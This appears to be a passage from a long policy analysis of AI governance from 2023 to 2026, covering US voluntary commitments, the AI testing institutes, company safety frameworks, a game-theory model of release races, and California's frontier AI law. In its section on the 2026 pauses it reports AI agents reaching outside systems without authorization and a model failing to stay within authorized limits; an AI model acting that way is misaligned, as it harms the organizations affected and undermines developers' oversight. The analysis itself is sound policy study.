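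Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They all made the same eight promises. The most important were to have employees and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share safety information with governments and each other, to publish what their models can and can't do, and to protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The promises were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

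The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4, so it did not apply to a new model that only matched the leader. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the companies' promises with what they had disclosed. It turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company runs a program to detect insider threats, and scored each company on evidence it had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

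These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company has a good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. Some signatories hardly develop models. The study also can't show that the commitments changed any company's behaviour, since OpenAI, for one, was already red-teaming its models before July 2023. Wang and colleagues mainly criticise the White House for not setting up a way to monitor the promises. Without one, even a company that kept every promise could not easily have proved it. They recommend a progress report from each company after six months, which would have taken little work.

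The commitments fail the first three tests of hardening. They arguably pass the fourth, because nobody cancelled them when the government changed in January 2025, but a new president has little reason to cancel unenforced commitments.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 had more force because it drew on an existing statute. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The order used that power to require reports to the government from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The company had to explain how it protected the model's weights and what its red-team tests had found. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing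 power.

Critics objected that Congress had written the act to keep the military supplied, not to supervise software. The reporting duty fell on very few companies. By outside estimates, no model released before Biden left office had crossed the main threshold, so the reports would mostly have concerned models still in training or planning. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly but never finalized it.

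The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported.

Much survived the order's repeal. Federal agencies kept the chief AI officers that the order had introduced, because the new administration's instructions of April 2025 retained them. California reused the order's main computing threshold in its law that year. The US AI Safety Institute also survived, because the Commerce Department had founded it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the order had not mentioned it.

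The institute's consortium of outside organizations started in 2024 with about 200 members. It had about 280 by the time NIST removed "safety" from the consortium's name in 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NIST has published no record of the consortium's meetings or achievements, so it's hard to know how much of its substantive work survived.

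The reporting duty was the order's main requirement for AI companies, and it was revoked in a single day. The parts that lasted either required nothing of the companies or were useful to the new administration.

### The Bletchley declaration and the Seoul commitments

Two days after Biden signed his order, 28 countries and the EU issued a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. They recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and agreed to study the risks together and develop their own policies. Getting the United States and China to sign the same text was a diplomatic achievement, but the commitments were too vague for anyone to count how many countries kept them. The declaration's clearest product is a recurring scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

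A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, also agreed with leading developers at Bletchley that governments should help test new models before release. This promise was more definite, but in April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the British institute pre-release access.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a written policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, before a summit in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the limits it had set. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that twelve of the twenty companies had published frameworks, though xAI's was only a draft. The other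 eight included Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

Twelve out of twenty companies is a respectable result for a promise with no penalty. The leading American developers all produced something. It probably helped that the pledge required a specific document by a set date, since any journalist could check whether it existed. The count doesn't show whether the documents were good or the companies followed them. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it had kept its promises, and no official body had the job of deciding who was right.

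In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the Seoul text was more precise than the Bletchley declaration, but it created no more obligation and no delegation.

### Two institutes without a statute

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce the government set up in the spring of 2023. The American institute, which later became CAISI, started from scratch inside NIST. Neither institute has ever had its own statute.

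| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023 | November 2023 |
| Legal basis | None of its own; part of the science and technology department | None of its own; part of the Commerce Department |
| Yearly budget | About £66 million | $10 million, plus a temporary loan |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Small, with strong technical experts |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
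| Power over developers | None | None |
| Publishes assessments | Yes | Not since June 2026 |

CAISI's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the British figure, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in the newsletter Transformer, puts British funding at "almost six times" CAISI's because it also counts a $10 million loan that CAISI is spending over two years. On either count, the United States has most of the leading developers but spends far less than Britain on testing their models.

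The two institutes worked closely together in their first year. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and that autumn the two institutes jointly tested new models from both companies before release and published the results. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that its staff could see what the models themselves could do. It could also run tests in classified settings and draw on experts from other agencies.

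That is impressive access for an office with no legal right to it, though the British institute seems to have done more with similar access. Transformer pointed out that the companies' safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, all released in 2026, listed several vulnerabilities found by the British testers and none found by CAISI. This is only suggestive, because CAISI may have reported some vulnerabilities privately.

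Deployment has outpaced the testers' methods as well as their budgets. Developers increasingly sell AI agents, and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely they act. A tester who checks only that an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made while booking it.

### CAISI from June 2025 to November 2026

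In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saying that regulation in the name of national security had limited innovators for too long. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that the institute would go on evaluating models and making voluntary agreements with companies, much as before. Judged by the fourth test, it had survived a change of government.

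In April 2026 the centre hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director. The White House had him removed four days into the job. The *Washington Post* reported that officials had only then realized he had worked at Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, took over and resigned in July. The administration did not explain why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while keeping his existing job. In November the centre still had no permanent leader.

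The administration also restricted what the centre could publish. In May, White House officials told it to take down an announcement of new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, the week after Trump signed an order on reviewing models before release, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing assessments while the administration carried out the order. The *Wall Street Journal* reported both instructions, citing unnamed sources, in an article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Testing continued internally. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

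The need for secrecy doesn't explain the halt very well. Keeping some findings secret is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help an attacker. But the instruction covered all of the centre's assessments, not just sensitive passages, and its recent public reports included assessments of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and test.

An order of 29 September directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI accordingly took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the change in wording has no effect on any statute. In October The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios,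 the president's science adviser. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed the further claim that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre.

In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think working closer to the president will give a neglected office more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the change necessary.

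The hopeful reading has some support, because independence had not brought CAISI much influence. It appears to have tested one of Anthropic's most advanced models days before the administration temporarily blocked them in June. But according to Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle among people with access to the president, and the evaluations had little effect on it. Britain's experience also suggests that an institute can be close to political leaders without losing its credibility. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute still publishes.

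But an informal arrangement gives CAISI influence only while the people it reports to want to listen. The centre could also gain influence while losing independence, so the two readings are compatible. With publication halted, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has softened a finding. The FDA's reviewers owed much of their authority to a reputation for careful work, which CAISI cannot earn with reports that only the White House reads. If the centre resumes publication and criticizes a model from a company the president likes, the worry about politicization will look exaggerated.

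### The bill to make CAISI permanent

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued at a January 2026 hearing that it was unhealthy for each new administration to create its own AI agency. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reported that at the same hearing Kratsios supported putting CAISI into law but wanted it to focus on technical standards.

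The House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill unanimously on 25 June. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's explanation is that a House rule barred the committee from authorizing more than $20 million. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, because an authorization only permits spending.

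The bill would therefore pass the first test of hardening and help with the second. It would not help with the third, because developers could still refuse access or ignore the results. But a statute would make it harder for an administration to close the centre quietly.

In mid-September the bill had not reached the House floor. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped to combine it with other AI bills for a vote in December. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors must start again.

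They would then face a different Congress. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Members have also become more ambitious. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Any of them would pass the third test, which Obernolte's bill isn't designed to meet. They are also much more likely than his bill to provoke a veto, and the Democrats don't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override one. Obernolte's more modest bill might therefore be easier to pass in 2027, if the sponsors of the stronger bills don't regard it as a distraction.

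### What has kept the British institute stable

The British institute has no more legal protection than CAISI, and a minister could close it without asking Parliament. Yet Labour kept the institute, which the Conservatives had founded, after winning the July 2024 election. The main change since then came in February 2025, when its name changed from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute.

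Steady funding is part of the explanation. Mint's *AI oversight* reported that the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026, after the OpenAI and Anthropic test incidents. A larger budget lets the institute hire good people and plan ahead, but it doesn't explain why two governments of different parties chose to fund it.

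Industry support can't fully explain the difference between the two institutes either. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) recounts that the trade association had asked for more money for the British institute and welcomed the increase. But OpenAI also lobbied for CAISI in Washington, and the administration silenced the center anyway. Stable leadership also separates the two less clearly than one might expect, since the British institute got an interim director in September 2025.

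The most plausible difference is that nobody powerful in Britain gains much from controlling or weakening the institute. Most of the companies whose models it tests are American or American-owned, and it can't delay a release. Its findings go to other parts of government that want them, including the National Cyber Security Centre. In Washington, a finding about a model can affect whether one of the country's most valuable companies may sell it. White House advisers who want faster releases and officials who want tighter security both have reason to fight over who does the testing. A statute would limit what the winner could do to the centre, but it would not end that fight.

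Britain's arrangement is therefore stable partly because the institute is weak. Developers cooperate because they get expert testing and some goodwill in return, and they can stop at any time. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the government would make the companies' testing promises legally binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. Almost two years later the government was still "examining stronger legal protections", according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The voluntary embryo authority of the 1980s also ran for years without legal powers, but clinics feared that Parliament would ban their research if they ignored it, and AI developers in Britain face no comparable threat.

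### The network of institutes and the UN bodies

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. They run joint tests and compare methods, which is useful because a benchmark can give different results in different languages and laboratories. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, so its name, too, no longer includes "safety". The network has no treaty basis and no power over developers. It relies on the money and access its members have at home, so a weaker CAISI also weakens the network.

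The United Nations has a firmer mandate but even less contact with the models. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms and write an annual summary of the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. Their reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, and they exclude military uses. The Dialogue brings governments, companies and other groups together to discuss the findings. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet next in New York in 2027.

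Both bodies depend largely on existing UN staff and resources. They can't inspect a model, demand a company's test results or make a binding rule. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can outlast any one government's opposition, because no single country can abolish it. But most of the leading developers are in the United States, and the panel's experts will have to rely on what those companies and the national institutes choose to publish.

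## Company safety frameworks under competition, 2023 to 2026

The testing institutes can tell a developer what its model can do, but the developer usually decides how to respond. A safety framework should settle that decision before the company has a finished model and customers waiting for it. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. By the spring of 2025, all three contained exceptions for what rivals might do.

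### How a framework works

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) applied from May 2025 to February 2026 and was fairly specific. For the danger that a model might help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it worked like this:

1. A model crosses the threshold if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such a weapon.
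2. Staff fully test a new model if it is notably more capable than the last one they fully tested. That means a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, or six months of accumulated improvements. If they can't show that the model is well short of the threshold, the company treats it as having crossed.
3. A model that crosses needs a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (ASL stands for "AI Safety Level"). They must withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights from most thieves, though not from a government that specifically targets the company. Anthropic expected security work at this level to occupy 5 to 10 percent of its employees.
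4. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Before going ahead, they share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

The testing rule is strict, because any doubt counts against the model. But two company officers make the final decision, and they also propose the policy changes that the board approves. A framework is therefore a provisional rule even when it is strictly worded.

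A safety framework can still affect what a company does. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. But eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but a standard puts little pressure on a company that can change it a week before having to meet it.

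Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the first year. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in the policy's change log that it finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. In the more concrete 2025 version, the company promised that if a model in training matched one that needed ASL-3 security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard."

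Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

The new policy still promises a delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it can too. Neither promise covers a close race against at least one careless rival, which is when market pressure is strongest.

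Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research would have required, at a minimum, protection against theft by state-level attackers. The 2026 policy instead lists roughly that level of security among its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious research projects on how to achieve it.

Anthropic described the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. But it also concedes in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen."

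The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken a promise, and that some now considered any company's safety commitments worthless. He also raised the worry that other companies would imitate Anthropic: "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

Anthropic had never promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. A footnote in its 2025 policy allowed it to lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The policy change was therefore smaller than some headlines suggested, but it reversed the default. Anthropic previously had to pause unless a reckless rival gave it a reason not to, whereas it can now continue unless it has a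 clear lead or strong evidence that its rivals are careful.

The timing also supports the critics. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but it said such automation was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause, because the required security was already in place, but crossing the next one might have. Anthropic gave up the pledge as it was becoming more likely to constrain the company, which is roughly what one would expect from Anthropic's own account of competition.

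In return, outsiders got more information. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If a report relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must approve it. If a report covers a highly capable model and the public version has significant redactions, an outside reviewer must see the full version. Since April 2026, the trust has had to approve the choice of reviewer. These rules improve disclosure, but none of them lets an outsider stop a release.

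By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had reached version 3.4, its ninth version in under three years. It now states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where it has not promised to. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." Some of this revision is desirable while knowledge is poor, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to say that the company broke a rule, because the rule may have changed in the meantime.

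### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI (2023) called its first Preparedness Framework "a living document". Under it, the company rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in several categories, and promised not to release any model still rated above medium after safeguards were applied.

The second version of OpenAI's framework, published in April 2025, allowed the release of "high risk" models with adequate safeguards. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would also consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Before relaxing its safeguards in this way, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

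OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for reducing them. This description has some merit. A biology model could be dangerous in principle but quite safe to release behind good filters, and the old system partly hid that distinction by rating the finished product. The clause about rivals is harder to describe as a stronger requirement.

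OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and said it would handle it through its terms of service and monitoring. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found the argument "entirely unpersuasive" because the old critical level had described a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests.

A year later, a law required OpenAI to address a risk close to persuasion, which it had removed from its voluntary rules. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework has risk tiers for "harmful manipulation" alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The EU code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, which isn't quite the same as persuasion.

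Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", which work much like Anthropic's thresholds. In February 2025 Google added recommended security levels for each one. It also warned that some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry applies them, so its adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did the same. In September 2025 Google added a level for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments. Revisions therefore don't always weaken a framework, though Google kept the condition about other developers.

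GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also credits the frameworks with providing a foundation for California's and New York's frontier AI laws and for the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers can thus make a company's provisional rule binding after the company itself has weakened it.

### Why waiting depends on the rival

Suppose two developers each have a finished model whose safeguards need another month of work. Each can wait or release now. The table shows one developer's payoffs in arbitrary units, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

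| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 4 | 0 |
| Company releases | 3 | 2 |

If both companies wait to release, they share the market and avoid an accident that could damage them both. If only one releases, it takes the other's customers but bears the risk of an accident alone. Its payoff is 3, and the company that waited gets nothing. If both release, they share the market but face a greater risk of an accident than if both had waited.

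A company does better by waiting if it expects its rival to wait (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), and better by releasing if it expects its rival to release (2 rather than 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game. If the rival waits with probability *p*, waiting is worth 4*p* on average and releasing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Waiting is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

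More rivals make it much harder for a company to justify delaying a release. If it has five independent competitors, and any one of them could take all the customers by releasing, the company would need to think each was about 92 percent likely to wait. Anthropic warns in its policy that it often won't have enough information to know whether its rivals are being careful. Outside inspections could therefore help even without penalties, because they would give each company a reason to trust the others.

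A small change in the numbers removes that option. If releasing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, each company does better by releasing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both waited than if both released. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, knowing that the rival will wait is no longer a reason to wait. A penalty of more than 1 for releasing would make waiting the best response to a rival that waits, and a penalty of more than 2 would make waiting best whatever the rival does.

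Anthropic and OpenAI talk as if they are in the assurance game, saying they would accept limits that applied to everyone. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would have good reason to say the same. Developers also compete repeatedly, releasing several models a year, so a company that abandons shared limits in March may find that its rivals no longer hold back in June. This favours cooperation as long as each company can see what the others did.

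### What a fine would deter

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's revenue had passed an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate, a month's revenue is about $5.4 billion. A fine of 3 percent of annual revenue, the EU's usual ceiling for providers of general-purpose models, would be about $2 billion.

Suppose the company could release a model a month early by skipping a required safeguard. If it were certain to pay the full fine, the model would have to add more than about 36 percent to that month's revenue ($1.95 billion divided by $5.42 billion) for the company to gain. With a one-in-four chance of the fine, the expected cost falls to about $0.5 billion, and the model would have to add only about 9 percent. That seems well within reach for a new flagship model in a market growing this fast.

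The revenue estimate is uncertain, but it cancels out if the fine and the month's revenue are both calculated from the same annual rate. The break-even point is then 36 percent multiplied by the probability of the fine, whatever the company's size.

Other assumptions matter more. The calculation treats all extra revenue as profit. If half of it went on computing costs, the break-even points would double to 72 and 18 percent. The calculation also assumes that the advantage ends after a month. If an early release won customers who stayed for six months, the break-even points would fall to 6 and 1.5 percent. The EU bases its fines on the previous year's turnover, which for a fast-growing company may be much lower than its current rate. If that turnover were a third of the current rate, the break-even points would fall to 12 and 3 percent.

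The example also omits every cost except the fine. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, which could cost a company far more than $2 billion, as could lawsuits and lost customers. Fines of this size probably can't deter an early release by themselves, so a regulator would need a good chance of detecting violations and a credible threat to stop sales.

### The pauses of 2026

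In the second half of 2026, some companies slowed down without a fine or an order. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had reached outside systems without authorization, both paused some training. OpenAI also halted the release of a model.

| What the company stopped | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training to prepare its latest models for release | August | Paused for two weeks |
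| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold by 18 August | Restarted 28 August |
| Anthropic: its higher-risk training environments | Disclosed 31 August | Paused for several weeks |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | September | Resumed 1 October after 11 days |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Shelved |

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them for completing tasks. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, much of which dated from 2023, and many projects would stay on hold until they met a tougher security standard. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said that however long the work took, "that's how long people are unable to proceed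 with their workloads", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after that announcement, according to its post *Path to Astra*. It began giving selected customers access to GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September.

OpenAI paused training again later that month, after a research model briefly gained limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company ended that pause after barring internet access for frontier training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

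The training pauses have therefore ended. It is less clear when Anthropic resumed the external cybersecurity tests it also halted in the summer. But OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra altogether. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters relayed on 28 September, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

An 11-day pause costs little compared with revenue. For a company earning $65 billion a year, an 11-day delay to a model that would add 20 percent to revenue costs about $0.4 billion, or a fifth of the fine in the example above. OpenAI also accepted a continuing expense, since its new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). This expense is probably better evidence of a change in priorities than a short pause,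 provided the company keeps paying it.

### Self-restraint, reputation or a wish for common rules

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating internationally. He committed Anthropic to admit the evaluators whatever its rivals did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay.

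The clearest evidence of self-restraint is that OpenAI shelved a release because of its own test results, before any customer had used the product and apparently without a regulator's order. Its September pause also followed an incident that was small compared with those of July.

But the company was under unusual scrutiny by then. Another serious incident would have been far more damaging in September than in June, both in court and with customers, so a purely selfish company might have done much the same. To separate the two explanations, we would need to see a company with no recent scandal accept an expensive delay. We would also need to know about pauses that companies never announced and risks they noticed and ignored.

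OpenAI's later statements fit a third explanation, that companies want to be careful, but only if their rivals have to be too. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on developers to agree on measures of AI progress and on how much monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that they cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards.

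Their first proposed threshold concerns whether a developer can reliably monitor what its model does. To compare models across companies, they suggested a set of tests including perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, as Anews reported. A shared scale would help with the information problem in the assurance game because each company could see how close its rivals were to the threshold, but it wouldn't stop a company that chose to cross it.

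A limit on capability would bind the leading developers first, because they are closest to it. This weakens the suspicion that they simply want to stop others from catching up. The suspicion is more convincing when applied to the cost of complying, because a large company can absorb 20 percent more computing much more easily than a small one can.

On 15 September Mark Zuckerberg implied that the proposed industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. If that account is accurate, the delay is some of the better evidence for self-restraint, since Meta had not been at the centre of the summer's incidents. It also supports Zuckerberg's view that companies can make these decisions separately. But Meta was trying to catch up with the leaders and had more to lose from a slowdown, and outsiders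 can't easily tell a safety delay from an ordinary engineering one.

His refusal also affects the other companies, because in the assurance game one large developer that won't commit may be enough to make waiting too risky for the rest. The willing companies could not easily solve this with a private agreement, because American antitrust law restricts deals between competitors about when to release their products. They would probably need the government to set the rule or at least approve it. On 9 September OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules, but the White House accord that it and Meta signed that month was voluntary.

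## Laws in the American states, 2024 to 2026

By the time OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed binding laws on frontier AI developers. All three laws draw heavily on SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

### The veto and the expert report

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to be able to turn their models off and to give safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours. Most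 importantly, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The penalty for a violation that hurt someone or threatened public safety could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model.

Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers supported SB 1047, while Meta and OpenAI opposed it. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), dated 29 September, Governor Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialized ones turned out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But he accepted that California might have to act alone, provided it had better evidence.

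The objection about size is hard to take at face value, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the same computing threshold and reserved most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The main differences were that SB 53 didn't restrict releases and carried much smaller penalties.

Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice. Their report of June 2025 took no position on any bill but recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which developers disclose how they manage risks and others check. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, built SB 53 around it. A California Assembly committee added more of the report's recommendations and a requirement that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, but the final law omitted that requirement. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.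 The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, still complained that developers would have to spend time and money on "hypothetical risks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

### What SB 53 requires

The act, which took effect in January 2026, covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or has started to. That total includes computing for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

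Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

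| Information | Who provides it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | The public | Reviewed yearly; changes published with reasons within 30 days |
| Report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments | The public | By the day of release |
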